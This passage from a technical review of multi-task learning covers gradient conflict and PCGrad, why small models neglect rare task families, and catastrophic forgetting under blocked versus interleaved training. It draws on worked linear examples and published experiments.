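Yu and colleagues' case for the method rests on larger steps. They argue that conflict is harmful when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss is highly curved. The larger gradient then dominates the update, and because the slope changes quickly along the step, its own family improves less than the gradient implies and the other family suffers more. They proved that PCGrad reaches a lower combined loss than the plain sum after one step if the curvature and the step size are large enough and

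cos φ ≤ −2‖g_A‖‖g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖² + ‖g_B‖²).

The right-hand side is about −0.75 in the example, so a cosine of −0.45 is not negative enough for the guarantee to apply. In experiments, they reported an improvement of more than 30 percentage points on multi-task reinforcement learning.

With more than two tasks, PCGrad removes the conflicts one after another, so the result depends on the order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method, notes that a random order is important for PCGrad to work well. This suggests that PCGrad's success may not come entirely from removing the conflicting parts.

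### The critics of gradient surgery

Two studies in 2022 questioned whether PCGrad and similar methods help at all. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) compared these methods with simply adding the losses, which they call unitary scalarization. The tests covered digit recognition, 40 attributes of celebrity faces, street scenes and simulated robot tasks. No method consistently beat the plain sum once it had standard protections against overfitting and unstable training. Kurin and colleagues think the plain sum did badly in the original PCGrad experiments on robot tasks because the rewards were not on a common scale. PCGrad also took about 35 times as long to train as the plain sum on the celebrity faces.

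Kurin and colleagues proved that PCGrad is equivalent to reweighting the task losses at every step. The direction (0.8, 2.4) in the example is 2g_A + 1.2g_B, so PCGrad gives A more weight relative to B. With three or more tasks, the random order makes these weights partly random. Kurin and colleagues also examined GradDrop, which randomly removes parts of gradients according to whether the tasks disagree in sign. On the celebrity faces, a version that ignored the signs did about as well. This suggests that GradDrop's effect had little to do with conflict, which is more direct evidence against the conflict explanation than a failure to beat the plain sum.

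In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested transformers that translated from English into two languages. For French and Chinese, they trained separate models with the share of French examples fixed at values from 10% to 90%. Raising the share improved French translation but worsened Chinese, producing a trade-off curve. PCGrad and the other multi-task optimization methods only reached points on that curve, so a suitable fixed mixture could have done just as well. Choosing the step size from a coarse set of values also caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed, enough to create an apparent advantage for a new method.

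Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special methods act as regularisers, reducing overfitting partly by stopping before the losses reach their minimum. Xin and colleagues argue that the methods only choose other points on the same trade-off curve. When Xin and colleagues paired French with Romanian, which had far fewer examples, the special methods weighted the two languages almost equally and did worse on new text than the best fixed mixture. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the methods regularise well.

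Later work also challenged the explanation based on early stopping. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (Mueller, Dredze and Andrews, 2025) found that PCGrad significantly changed results on new images for four tasks in CIFAR-100, a collection of labelled images, improving some and worsening others. All four tasks had a higher minimum training loss with PCGrad than with the plain sum, so early stopping could not explain which ones benefited.

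The critics' results do not show that conflict is harmless. The trade-off between French and Chinese in Xin and colleagues' experiments shows that the two languages interfered with each other. PCGrad can only change the balance between tasks at each step, which may not be enough when no setting of the shared weights works well for both.

### Conflict and performance on new data

Mueller and colleagues also tested directly whether conflict predicts performance. They divided CIFAR-100 into 20 classification tasks, chose three as targets, and trained each target with many random sets of partner tasks. The tasks shared most of a network but had separate output layers. They measured conflict as the cosine between the target's gradient and the summed gradient of all the tasks. A lower cosine meant that the partners pulled training further from the direction best for the target.

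The amount of gradient conflict had almost no correlation with accuracy on new images. For the task of telling types of fish apart, the partner tasks that caused the most conflict produced the best accuracy. Yet more conflict did go with higher values on three measures that previous research had linked to poor performance on new data: how sharply the loss rose when the weights changed slightly, how much the gradient varied between examples, and the Fisher information early in training, which reflects how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights.

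This is good evidence that conflict can harm optimization without harming the final result, but it covers only three small image tasks. Each had about 2,500 training images, so overfitting could easily outweigh any difficulty in reducing the training loss. When every prompt has a new function, as in Garg and colleagues' experiments, training loss and performance on new functions are almost the same, so harm to optimization should matter much more.

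Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, reached a more favourable conclusion about gradients as predictors. They trained networks to predict properties of molecules and compared joint with separate training for pairs of properties. The correlation between the cosine of a pair's gradients and the benefit of joint training was 0.71. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3% on average, while pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8%. The second group could include pairs with gradients at right angles as well as conflicting ones, so a lack of alignment, rather than conflict, may have predicted the harm.

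Zhang and Cheng explain the mixed results elsewhere by arguing that gradients reflect how tasks are related only if the tasks share inputs. When they reduced the proportion of shared molecules below about 30%, the gradients no longer reflected how closely the properties were related. The CIFAR-100 tasks have no images in common, which might explain why Mueller and colleagues found no relationship. However, Zhang and Cheng overstate this when they claim that gradients from separate examples contain no information about the relationship. Two large samples from the same distribution produce nearly the same average gradient even if no example appears in both. Researchers could avoid the problem for linear and quadratic functions by using the same inputs for both families.

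### Conflict as useful regularisation

The fish result fits an argument that conflicting gradients can regularise a model and improve its performance on new data. *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts* (Jeong and Yoon, 2025) attributes this argument to Jiang and colleagues.

In the two-weight example, A and B pull the first weight in opposite directions, so the summed gradient leaves it unchanged. If A's pull came from peculiarities of a few training examples, this cancellation keeps the model from memorising them, but if it came from something the model needs to learn for A, the cancellation blocks useful progress. The gradients are identical in both cases, so measuring their conflict cannot tell the cases apart.

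Jeong and Yoon found some support for this in vision transformers. When they replaced the shared parameters that had the most conflict with separate ones for each task, the models overfitted. But this change also adds parameters, which can itself cause overfitting. They still regard conflict as a main cause of negative transfer, and their own method is designed to reduce it in the model's activations.

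Any benefit of this kind requires data that the model can overfit. It is plausible when a model sees a few thousand images many times, but much less plausible when every prompt contains a new function.

### What a measured conflict shows

Suppose the two gradients have a cosine of −0.2 halfway through joint training on linear and quadratic functions. A sufficiently small gradient step on linear functions alone would then raise the quadratic loss. The finished model may still do as well on quadratic functions as a specialist, because training could reach weights that suit both families. Harm is also possible when the cosine is zero or positive, since the step might be too large for the first-order formula to hold, or the gradients might conflict later.

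The cosine is least informative at the end of training. If a model trained on the sum of two losses has fully converged, its summed gradient is zero, so g_A = −g_B. Either both gradients are zero, or they have the same length and opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. In the second case, a small change to the weights could reduce either family's loss, but only by raising the other's, as one would expect in a compromise solution.

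Training usually stops slightly before this point. The remaining gradients can be tiny and still point in nearly opposite directions, even if the model performs almost perfectly on both families. Their lengths are therefore more informative than the cosine between them. If both lengths are close to zero when measured on large samples, the families are no longer competing at those weights, although training on one family alone might still have reached a better solution elsewhere.

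## Why do small models fail to learn rare families?

If 95% of the training data comes from one family, a model can reach a low average loss while learning nothing about the rest. Larger models often go on to learn the rare families, while smaller ones often don't. *Why Larger Models Learn More* traces this difference to competition for capacity. Narrow networks used their neurons for the common tasks and failed at the rare ones, even though a network of the same width could represent a solution to them. Updates from the common tasks also undid what a narrow network had learned about a rare task before the next example of it arrived.

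### Ranking features by utility

The researchers worked this out in a simple model with K regression tasks. Each task is a single linear formula, so the network has nothing to infer from context, but the tasks compete for shared weights as families do. The input is a vector of 1,024 random numbers. Each task depends on a set of features, which are orthogonal directions in the input, and no two tasks share a feature. The strength of feature j in task k, written λ_kj, is the variance it contributes to the task's target.

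A linear encoder, which all the tasks share, compresses the input to N numbers. A separate linear decoder for each task then turns these N numbers into a prediction, and a label on each example selects the decoder. N is the width of the network. With the best possible decoders, the loss on a task equals the total strength of the features that the encoder leaves out. If a proportion π_k of the examples comes from task k, leaving out one of its features adds

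u_kj = π_k λ_kj

to the average loss. This product of frequency and strength is the feature's utility, and the best encoder of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. The mathematics is that of principal component analysis: the utilities are the eigenvalues of a matrix that combines all the tasks, and the loss is lowest when the encoder's N directions span the N leading eigenvectors.

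Suppose two families have frequencies 0.95 and 0.05, and the features in each have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The features then rank as follows.

| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common family, first | 0.950 |
| 2 | Common family, second | 0.238 |
| 3 | Common family, third | 0.106 |
| 4 | Common family, fourth | 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare family, first | 0.050 |
| 6 | Common family, fifth | 0.038 |

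A network of width 4 learns nothing about the rare family, while a network of width 5 learns the family's first feature. The second feature has a utility of 0.0125 and ranks tenth, so a network needs a width of 10 to learn it.

A width-4 network trained only on the rare family would keep that family's first four features, which carry about 87% of its signal. A width-4 network trained on both families captures none of that signal. This negative transfer arises from how the loss weights the families. At width 5, the two families use separate directions, so removing the rare family's direction would not harm the common one. But the network still does worse on each family than a width-5 network trained only on that family would, so negative transfer can occur even when families use separate directions.

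Utility also helps explain why Panwar and colleagues' joint model neglected sparse regression at first but learned both families when sparse prompts made up 87% of the data. At that share, frequency times output variance was about 2.6 for both families.

An encoder direction could also point partway between two features, but in this model that never gives a lower loss than pointing at the better of the two. If the fourth direction turns by an angle θ from the common family's fourth feature towards the rare family's first, the loss changes by (0.059 − 0.050) sin²θ, which is positive, so gradient descent turns the direction back. If there were a fifth direction and it turned from the common family's fifth feature towards the same rare feature, the loss would change by (0.038 − 0.050) sin²θ. Because this is negative, the direction would keep turning until it reached the rare feature.

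### The critical width

A task's critical width is the smallest width at which the best encoder includes any of the task's features. For the rare family in the example, it is 5. The researchers tested the prediction most directly with 32 tasks of one feature each, where the frequency of the kth most common task was proportional to 1/k², so the predicted critical width of task k was k. They trained networks of 17 different widths between 1 and 64. The width at which the encoder began to capture each task matched the prediction to within the gap between neighboring tested widths.

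Longer training did not help the tasks that fell outside the network's capacity. With several features per task, the researchers trained networks of six widths for a million steps instead of the usual 100,000. The tasks that fitted had almost no loss by step 100,000. The others stayed close to the loss of a network that always predicts the average, and showed no sign of improving.

Frequency alone doesn't determine what a network learns. In the main experiments, the first five features carried 90% of every task's signal. In one variant, the number of features needed to reach 90% ranged from 2 for the most common task to 12 for the rarest. The networks in that variant learned the rarest task's third feature before some of the weaker features of more common tasks. Ranking the features by utility still predicted the losses well. In this model, a complex task is hard for a narrow network because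 many of its features matter and each needs its own direction.

### Why common families stop interfering

The ranking describes the best encoder, but not how training reaches it. For that, the researchers looked at the gradient from the common tasks. Let δ be the loss that remains on those tasks, weighted by their frequencies, and let u₁ be the highest utility among their features. The length of their gradient with respect to the encoder is then at most

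2√(u₁δ).

A wider network fits more of the common features, so δ falls and the common tasks can no longer produce large updates. In the example, δ is about 0.21 when the encoder holds four common features and 0.11 when it holds eight. In the experiments, the encoder captured no more of the rarest task than a random encoder would until δ fell below a predicted threshold. It then captured much more.

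The bound guarantees a weak gradient when δ is small, but the gradient can also be weak when δ is large, because a narrow network that has reached its best encoder also has zero gradient on the common tasks. Narrow and wider networks respond differently when an update moves the encoder slightly towards a rare feature. In the width-4 network, the common family pulls the fourth direction back with a force proportional to 0.059, while the rare family pulls it forward with a force proportional to only 0.050. A wider network has a spare direction in which the rare family's pull is stronger than the common family's.

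### Learning and forgetting between examples

With a single neuron and two tasks of one feature each, the whole process comes down to one angle. Let θ be 0 when the neuron represents only the common task and 90° when it represents only the rare one. With step size η, the updates are

- common task: θ → θ − η sin 2θ
- rare task: θ → θ + η sin 2θ

The two gradients point in exactly opposite directions at every angle in between. When θ is near zero, each rare example multiplies it by about 1 + 2η and each common example multiplies it by about 1 − 2η, so G common examples in a row multiply it by about e^(−2ηG). With η = 0.01 and 19 common examples after each rare one, θ ends each cycle about 30% smaller than it began, because the common examples undo more than the neuron learned from the rare one.

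Small models forget rare families between examples, because even interleaved training leaves long gaps between them. Each gap resembles a short block of training on the common family. In a simulation with two neurons and task frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, each neuron specialised in a different task and the network retained the rare task.

To separate the effect of gaps between rare examples from the effect of rarity, the researchers varied the gaps but kept the total number of rare examples the same. They withheld the rarest of 32 tasks for a fixed number of steps, then added all the missed examples to one batch. That task supplied about 6 in every 10,000 examples, so with batches of 512, a gap of 64 steps led to a batch with about 20 rare examples and a gap of 1,280 steps to one with about 400. They used six gap lengths and networks of different widths up to 256.

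Networks of every width had learned less of the rare task by the end of training when the gaps between batches containing it were longer, but the decline was much steeper in narrow networks. With the longest gap, a narrow network's representation of the rare task improved after each of these batches, then decayed almost to nothing before the next. Wider networks kept enough of each improvement to build on it. The gaps had little effect on the common tasks.

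Some of the decline at long gaps may be due to how the weights were updated rather than to forgetting. The researchers trained with a version of Adam and capped the length of each gradient, so a batch with 20 times as many rare examples did not move the weights 20 times as far. Even a network that forgot nothing might therefore learn less when the rare examples were concentrated in a few batches than when they were spread over many. The decay between batches is better evidence of forgetting, because the researchers observed it directly and the update method would not explain it.

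*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes a similar limit for facts. If the interval between mentions of a fact exceeds a "learnability threshold", the model cannot learn the fact. Training with smaller batches lowered this threshold because the model forgot faster.

### Rare tasks in OLMo models

*Why Larger Models Learn More* then tested its account on OLMo, a family of language models with public code and training data. The experiments used five model sizes, labelled 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B after their approximate parameter counts, and trained them on up to 210 billion tokens (word fragments) of ordinary text. They added one of two tasks that the text was otherwise unlikely to contain.

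Both tasks used 100 randomly chosen tokens, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model saw two of these tokens and had to predict a third that showed whether the first had the lower value. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" meant true. In the addition task, the third token was the one whose value equalled the sum of the other two, modulo 100. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, and the researchers held out half for testing, so a model could pass the test only by working out the hidden values or something equivalent. The frequency of examples ranged from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches.

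Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones did. Within a run, models learned the more frequent tasks first. The researchers found this by comparing the inserted comparison task with two tasks that occur naturally in the text: continuing "it has increased from x to" with a larger number, and adding two numbers below 100. Models also had a higher loss on the comparison task when its examples came in widely separated groups, even though the total number of examples was the same.

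The effect of model size depended on how often the task appeared in training. At about 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve of task loss against general language loss, though larger models moved along it faster. At one example per batch, the smaller models diverged from this curve one after another, and their task losses levelled off at different values while those of larger models kept falling. At this frequency, larger models also reached a lower task loss for the same amount of computation.

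To look for interference, the researchers inserted 100 comparison examples every 100 batches and studied the neurons with the largest gradients in the first MLP layer. They measured the cosine similarity between each batch's gradient and the gradient of the comparison loss over all 10,000 examples. For batches containing the task, the similarity was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1B model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300M model, but it varied widely from batch to batch in the 20M model. For ordinary text alone, it was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20M model and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1B model.

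The researchers interpret this as interference in the small model and almost none in the large one. But the average cosine in the small model was positive, so by the first-order formula, a small gradient step on ordinary text would usually have helped the comparison task. The large swings may matter more than the average, because they show that ordinary text moved the small model's task neurons unpredictably. Chance alone would produce some of that movement. The 20M model's residual stream has 192 dimensions and the 1B model's has 2,048, so for the same number of neurons, random gradients would have cosines about three times as large in the small model. The retention experiments are better evidence for the interference account than these cosines.

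### A threshold for facts and for slopes

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) independently found the same pattern in a different family of language models, Pythia. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, they trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on a mix of web text and invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer.

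For a given mixture, models below a certain size memorised almost none of the biographies, while models slightly above it memorised most of them. The share of biographies in the data had a similar threshold. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when they made up a quarter of the data or less, and its accuracy rose steadily only above 30%. Gu and colleagues saw the abrupt change in the loss on unseen text as well as in accuracy, so scoring answers as simply right or wrong did not cause it.

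Extra training made little difference. When biographies made up 20% of the data, the 70-million-parameter model was trained on each one about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero. Slower learning alone does not easily explain this.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing a model to someone packing a knapsack. A model with limited capacity should spend each unit of it wherever the loss falls most. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as a constant plus A·M^(−α), one more unit of capacity reduces it by about αA·M^(−α−1). A fact is worth storing only if it saves more than that, so the lowest frequency at which a model learns it should be proportional to

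1/M^(α+1).

This is close to the utility rule, but it uses frequency times the saving per unit of capacity instead of frequency times strength. Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 for their web text, which gives an exponent of 1.283. They measured an exponent of 1.152, so a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

The explanation led to a remedy, which is to remove some of the rare data. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies, even when they made up 30% of the data. Accuracy rose to 37% when Gu and colleagues removed half of the biographies, so that each remaining one appeared more often, but it was near zero when they kept 62.5%.

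Unlike biographies, which are separate facts, a family such as linear functions is a procedure that works for endless new instances. Gu and colleagues therefore also tested the calculation of a slope from two points. The coordinates were whole numbers from 0 to 99, which allows almost 100 million different questions, too many for small models to memorise. They found the same thresholds in model size and frequency. Discarding part of the data would not help in the same way, because every question already uses the same procedure.

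### What the linear model leaves out

In the researchers' linear model, features from different tasks never overlap, so learning one task cannot help with another. The utility rule extends easily to shared features, because their utilities add up. If the rare family's first feature were the same as the common family's fourth, its utility would be 0.059 + 0.050 = 0.109. It would then rank third, so a network of width 3 would learn it. This fits Both and colleagues' finding that joint training on addition and multiplication can reduce the model size needed, although their explanation also involves what training can discover.

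The linear encoder is more limited than a nonlinear network. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained small nonlinear networks to compress many features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. Depending on how training controlled the size of the weights, the networks either kept the most frequent features and dropped the rest, much like the linear encoder, or represented every feature using overlapping directions, which is called strong superposition. Under strong superposition, the loss came from interference between the overlapping features and was inversely proportional to the number of dimensions.

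Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in the language models they studied. If task families behaved like the features in those models, a small model would represent a rare family with some noise rather than leave it out. But the evidence concerns how models represent individual tokens in the final layer, and according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), it doesn't identify what determines the loss in the rest of the network. Small Pythia models failed to learn some biographies, which suggests that real transformers also leave some material out.

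Tasks cannot share a direction in the linear model because every input contains random values for every task's features. A direction that mixes a common and a rare feature produces the sum of two unrelated numbers, and no decoder can separate them. If each task's input had zeros for the other task's features, both tasks could use one direction, because it would carry only one number at a time, which that task's decoder could rescale. Arithmetic and French translation are probably closer to this case, because a typical input involves only one of them. Linear and quadratic functions are closer to the first case, because any input x also determines its squares.

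The separate decoders and task labels make learning easier than it is for a transformer that must infer the family from its prompt. Chen and colleagues' two-layer model learned ten rules when tags named them but only two when it had to infer them. A small transformer could therefore fail on a rare family because it cannot recognise the family, even if it has the features needed to make the predictions.

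### Other effects of size

A rival explanation is that small models lack expressivity, meaning that no setting of their weights can solve the task. The comparison task is evidence against this, since the small OLMo models did as well as larger ones, relative to their general language loss, when examples were frequent enough. The addition results are less clear, because only the larger models moved from memorising examples to answering new ones, and only at the higher frequencies. A lack of expressivity may be why the smallest models failed there.

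Another possible explanation is sample efficiency, meaning that larger models may learn more from each example. This matches the OLMo results at moderate frequencies, where size changed only the speed of learning. It does not easily explain why losses levelled off at one example per batch, or why a model failed to learn some biographies after 3,000 repetitions. However, a flat loss curve is weak evidence that a model will never learn, since the losses of Kim and colleagues' models stayed flat for long periods before suddenly improving.

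Size can also affect how easily training finds a solution. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) treats learning as acquiring many separate skills, and trains networks on a mixture of parity tasks with different frequencies. The effect of network size did not quite match the theory, possibly because size affects optimization as well as capacity. A wider network also begins training with more random features, so it is more likely to have some that resemble what a rare task needs. *Why Larger Models Learn More* describes expressivity and sample efficiency as complementary to its own account.

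Rarity does not necessarily prevent learning when a model has enough capacity. *In-Context Convergence of Transformers* (2023) analyzes in-context learning when one feature is common and all the others are rare. It proves that the transformer takes longer to learn the rare features but eventually predicts them as accurately as the common one.

Capacity also limits what a model can learn after training on a mixture. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small transformers on English and Spanish text, then continued with Spanish alone. They penalised changes in the model's predictions on text that it had generated itself. This prevented almost all forgetting when the model had spare capacity, but a model that was nearly full could learn more Spanish only by losing some of what it had learned before.

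## What happens when families arrive in blocks?

A small model can forget a rare family between one example of it and the next. In blocked training, that gap lasts for the rest of the run, because the first family contributes no gradient after its block ends. How much the model forgets depends on how far the second block moves the weights and how sensitive the first family's loss is to those specific changes.

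### Forgetting near a minimum

Suppose training on family A has reached a minimum of A's loss, at weights θ_A, and training on family B then changes the weights by Δ. A's loss changes by

L_A(θ_A + Δ) − L_A(θ_A) = g_A·Δ + ½ Δᵀ H_A Δ + O(‖Δ‖³),

where g_A and H_A are the gradient and the second-derivative matrix of A's loss at θ_A, and the last term shrinks with the cube of the change. At a minimum g_A is zero, so all the forgetting comes from the second-order and higher terms, as *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) concludes. For a small change,

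forgetting ≈ ½ Δᵀ H_A Δ.

The estimated increase in the old loss is half the squared weight change, weighted by the curvature of that loss. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, moving the weights by 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.5 in the steep direction and 0.00005 in the flat one. How much a model forgets therefore depends on the direction its weights move as well as the distance. *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025) applies the formula to the fine-tuning of language models and argues for avoiding changes in the steep directions.

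*Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) gives a version of the formula that uses the Fisher information as the curvature and applies only to small updates. Training on a whole block rarely produces a small update, so for a transformer the formula is more useful for explaining forgetting than for predicting how much occurs.

### Two tasks at an angle

A linear model with two weights, w, serves as a simple example. Task A has one input, a = (1, 0), with target 1, and its loss is ½(w·a − 1)². Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches w = (1, 0). Task B also has one input, a unit vector b at an angle φ to a, with target 1.

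The gradient of B's loss always points along b, so training on B moves the weights along b until w·b = 1. At the start of the block w·b is cos φ, which leaves an error of 1 − cos φ, so the total change is Δ = (1 − cos φ)b. The curvature of A's loss is 1 along a and zero at right angles to it. Only the part of Δ that lies along a does any damage, and that part has length (1 − cos φ)cos φ. The formula is exact here, because the loss is quadratic:

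forgetting = ½ (1 − cos φ)² cos² φ.

| Angle φ | Initial error on B | Overlap, cos φ | Forgetting of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.007 |
| 45° | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.021 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.031 |
| 75° | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.018 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Forgetting requires both an error on the new task and an overlap with the old one. At 0° the model already solves B, so its weights don't change. At 90° the model still has to learn B from scratch, but doing so doesn't affect A. Between 0° and 90°, forgetting is worst at 60°, where the weights end at (1.25, 0.43) and the model predicts 1.25 for task A instead of 1. Beyond 90° the overlap is negative and forgetting rises steeply, reaching 2 at 180°, where b = −a and the tasks contradict each other.

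The model forgets A even though, at every angle below 180°, the weights (1, tan(φ/2)) solve both tasks perfectly.

### Does similarity protect the old task?

The idea that moderately similar tasks interfere most has support from more general theory. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, analysed two linear regression tasks. They made the second task by randomly rotating the first task's inputs within a fraction α of the available dimensions, so the tasks are identical at α = 0 and least alike at α = 1. When the data occupy very few of the dimensions, the worst-case expected forgetting, after scaling, is

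α²(1 − α)².

With α = 1 − cos φ, this has the same form as the worked example, apart from the factor of ½. It peaks at α = 0.5.

The angle of the peak depends on the assumptions. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) puts it at 45° for two tasks, holding the length of the joint solution fixed. But in the worked example, that length grows from 1 to about 1.41 as the angle increases from 0° to 90°, which moves the peak to 60°.

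Spare capacity affects forgetting more than the exact angle between tasks does. When the data fill all the dimensions, Goldfarb and colleagues find that forgetting is 2α, so the least similar tasks cause the most forgetting. Random directions are almost at right angles in a large space but typically about 45° apart in two dimensions, so unrelated tasks interfere less in a model with plenty of spare capacity.

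They saw a weaker version of this in networks that classified images of handwritten digits. The second task scrambled a central square of pixels in each 28-by-28 image. Networks with 400 units per hidden layer forgot most when the square was roughly 16 to 24 pixels wide, and less when the whole image was scrambled. In networks with 20 units per layer, fully scrambled images caused about as much forgetting as partly scrambled ones.

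What counts as similar also depends on the network's earlier training. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, got seemingly contradictory results from two experiments on photographs. A network that first learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when its second task also involved objects than when it involved animals. When a network instead first learned two animals and two objects together, later training on objects hurt the old object categories more than the animals.

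Their explanation is that training in the first experiment didn't push the network to represent animals and objects differently, so a task about animals overlapped with what it had learned while still producing errors. The network in the second experiment had learned to separate the two. To test this, they added a third category of assorted other images to the first task, which encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, and forgetting became milder. Most of the damage was in the layers nearest the output, but we can't tell from a drop in accuracy whether the old skill is still in the weights.

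The evidence on similarity is mixed. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two studies that found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity, and a 2013 study in which the effect of similarity varied with the network's activation function. None of these experiments used a transformer that learns in context, but they suggest that the formulas for two families are poor predictors of how much one will disturb the other, because that depends on the overlap between the features the network has learned.

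### Linear, quadratic and cubic functions

The most direct test with in-context learning comes from Bhasin and colleagues. Their transformers had 22.4 million parameters and trained for 500,000 steps on prompts of 100 pairs. Every function depended on the input only through t = w·x:

- linear: t
- quadratic: (t + (t² − 1)/√2)/√2
- cubic: (t + (t² − 1)/√2 + (t³ − 3t)/√6)/√3

They built the families from these terms because the terms are uncorrelated when t has a standard normal distribution. But the families share terms, so their outputs for the same w are correlated, at 0.71 for linear and quadratic, 0.82 for quadratic and cubic, and 0.58 for linear and cubic.

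The table shows which families each model could fit accurately, given enough pairs. "Cumulative" is the hybrid schedule that Bhasin and colleagues call "mixed".

| Training | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear only | yes | no | no |
| Quadratic only | no | no | no |
| Cubic only | no | yes | yes |
| Blocked | no | no | no |
| Fully interleaved | yes | no | yes |
| Cumulative | yes | yes | yes |

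Bhasin and colleagues think the cumulative model beat the blocked one because returning to earlier families prevented catastrophic forgetting. Forgetting can explain why the blocked model failed on linear functions, but not why it failed on cubic ones, which it had only just finished training on. A lack of cubic examples doesn't explain it either, because the blocked model spent a third of its training on them, while the cumulative model spent only a ninth (a third of the final third). Perhaps the blocked model had lost, or never acquired, something that makes cubic functions easier to learn, but the experiment did not test this.

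The evidence for an advantage on quadratic functions comes from only ten runs. Three of the five cumulative models, each with a different random seed, converged on quadratics (a normalised squared error below 1), while none of the five models trained on quadratics alone did. If the schedule made no difference, three successes among ten runs would all fall in the cumulative group one time in 12. The architecture can represent a solution, since the cubic-only model fitted quadratic functions well, but the models trained on quadratics alone did not learn one, much as small models failed to learn a good method for addition.

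Bhasin and colleagues base their claim of data efficiency on the cumulative model matching the cubic-only model with one ninth as many cubic examples. When the first cubic examples arrived, the cumulative model's error was about 200, compared with 450 for a model with random weights. It had spent the rest of its training on linear and quadratic functions, so it needed fewer cubic examples but not less training overall.

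### Does the order itself matter?

Bhasin and colleagues suspect that the fully interleaved model failed to learn the quadratics because it never had a stable period to adapt to one family. Other experiments only partly support the idea that easy families should come first.

In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025), a transformer could not learn to apply four functions in a row when it trained on that task alone. It succeeded when the data also included single functions and chains of two. The data mixed all three lengths evenly from the start, so the model did not need to train on the easier tasks first.

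Starting with the easy tasks can even hurt generalisation. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025), a model trained for 25,000 steps on basic functions and then 25,000 on combinations of them generalised worse than a model trained on everything in random order. The second stage seems to have left out the basic functions, which would make this schedule closer to Bhasin and colleagues' blocked training than to their cumulative training.

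When tasks must be trained in blocks, placing similar tasks next to each other may hurt performance. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) reports training networks on four tasks in sequence: responding towards a stimulus or away from it, each with or without a delay. Networks did worse when the two "towards" tasks came before the two "away" tasks than when the two types alternated. The proposed reason is that training on two similar tasks in a row confines the network to a narrow set of directions, which makes the opposite response harder to learn.

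Apparent effects of order can also be noise. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, fine-tuned language models on pairs of skills from competition mathematics. Across the six pairs, the largest difference from swapping the order was 6.2 percentage points, large enough to look real with three seeds, but two repeats of the same procedure gave differences of 1.0 and −1.5 points. In a single run, the apparent advantage of one order over the other also changed sign during training. Differences between schedules seen in only one or a few runs, including some of those above, may therefore be noise.

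The best order also depends on the goal. Rød and colleagues found that when a prompt switched task families partway through, models trained in blocks ending with the new family recovered fastest, and fully interleaved models were the least robust.

### Blocks in the prompt and blocks in training

In the experiment on sorting items into categories, Russin and colleagues either grouped both the prompt examples and the training steps or shuffled both. They varied the two separately in another experiment, where a transformer had to learn where 25 coloured animals belonged on a grid. In the rule-like version, colour set one coordinate and species the other. In the rotated version, they turned the grid by 45°, so changing either feature changed both coordinates.

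Each prompt gave the locations of nine animals, which made up one row and one column of the grid. After the transformer had trained on 12,000 rule-like tasks with the row and column grouped in the prompt, Russin and colleagues trained it on one new task. With blocked steps, it practised one group of animals for a while and then the other.

| Task | Examples in the prompt | In-context accuracy before further training | Forgetting with blocked steps | Forgetting with interleaved steps |
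|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-like | grouped | 100% | no | no |
| Rule-like | shuffled | 23% | yes | no |
| Rotated | grouped | 0.4% | yes | no |
| Rotated | shuffled | 0.2% | yes | no |

Forgetting happened only when the training steps came in blocks and the model could not already solve the task in context. Grouping the examples in the prompt never caused it. As the worked example shows, the weights change in proportion to the error on the new material, so they barely change when in-context learning leaves almost no error.

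The failure of in-context learning seems to matter more than the rotation. When the earlier training used rotated tasks instead, the model could solve new rotated tasks in context but showed forgetting on the rule-like ones. This forgetting was milder, though, and interleaving no longer had an advantage by the fourth block.

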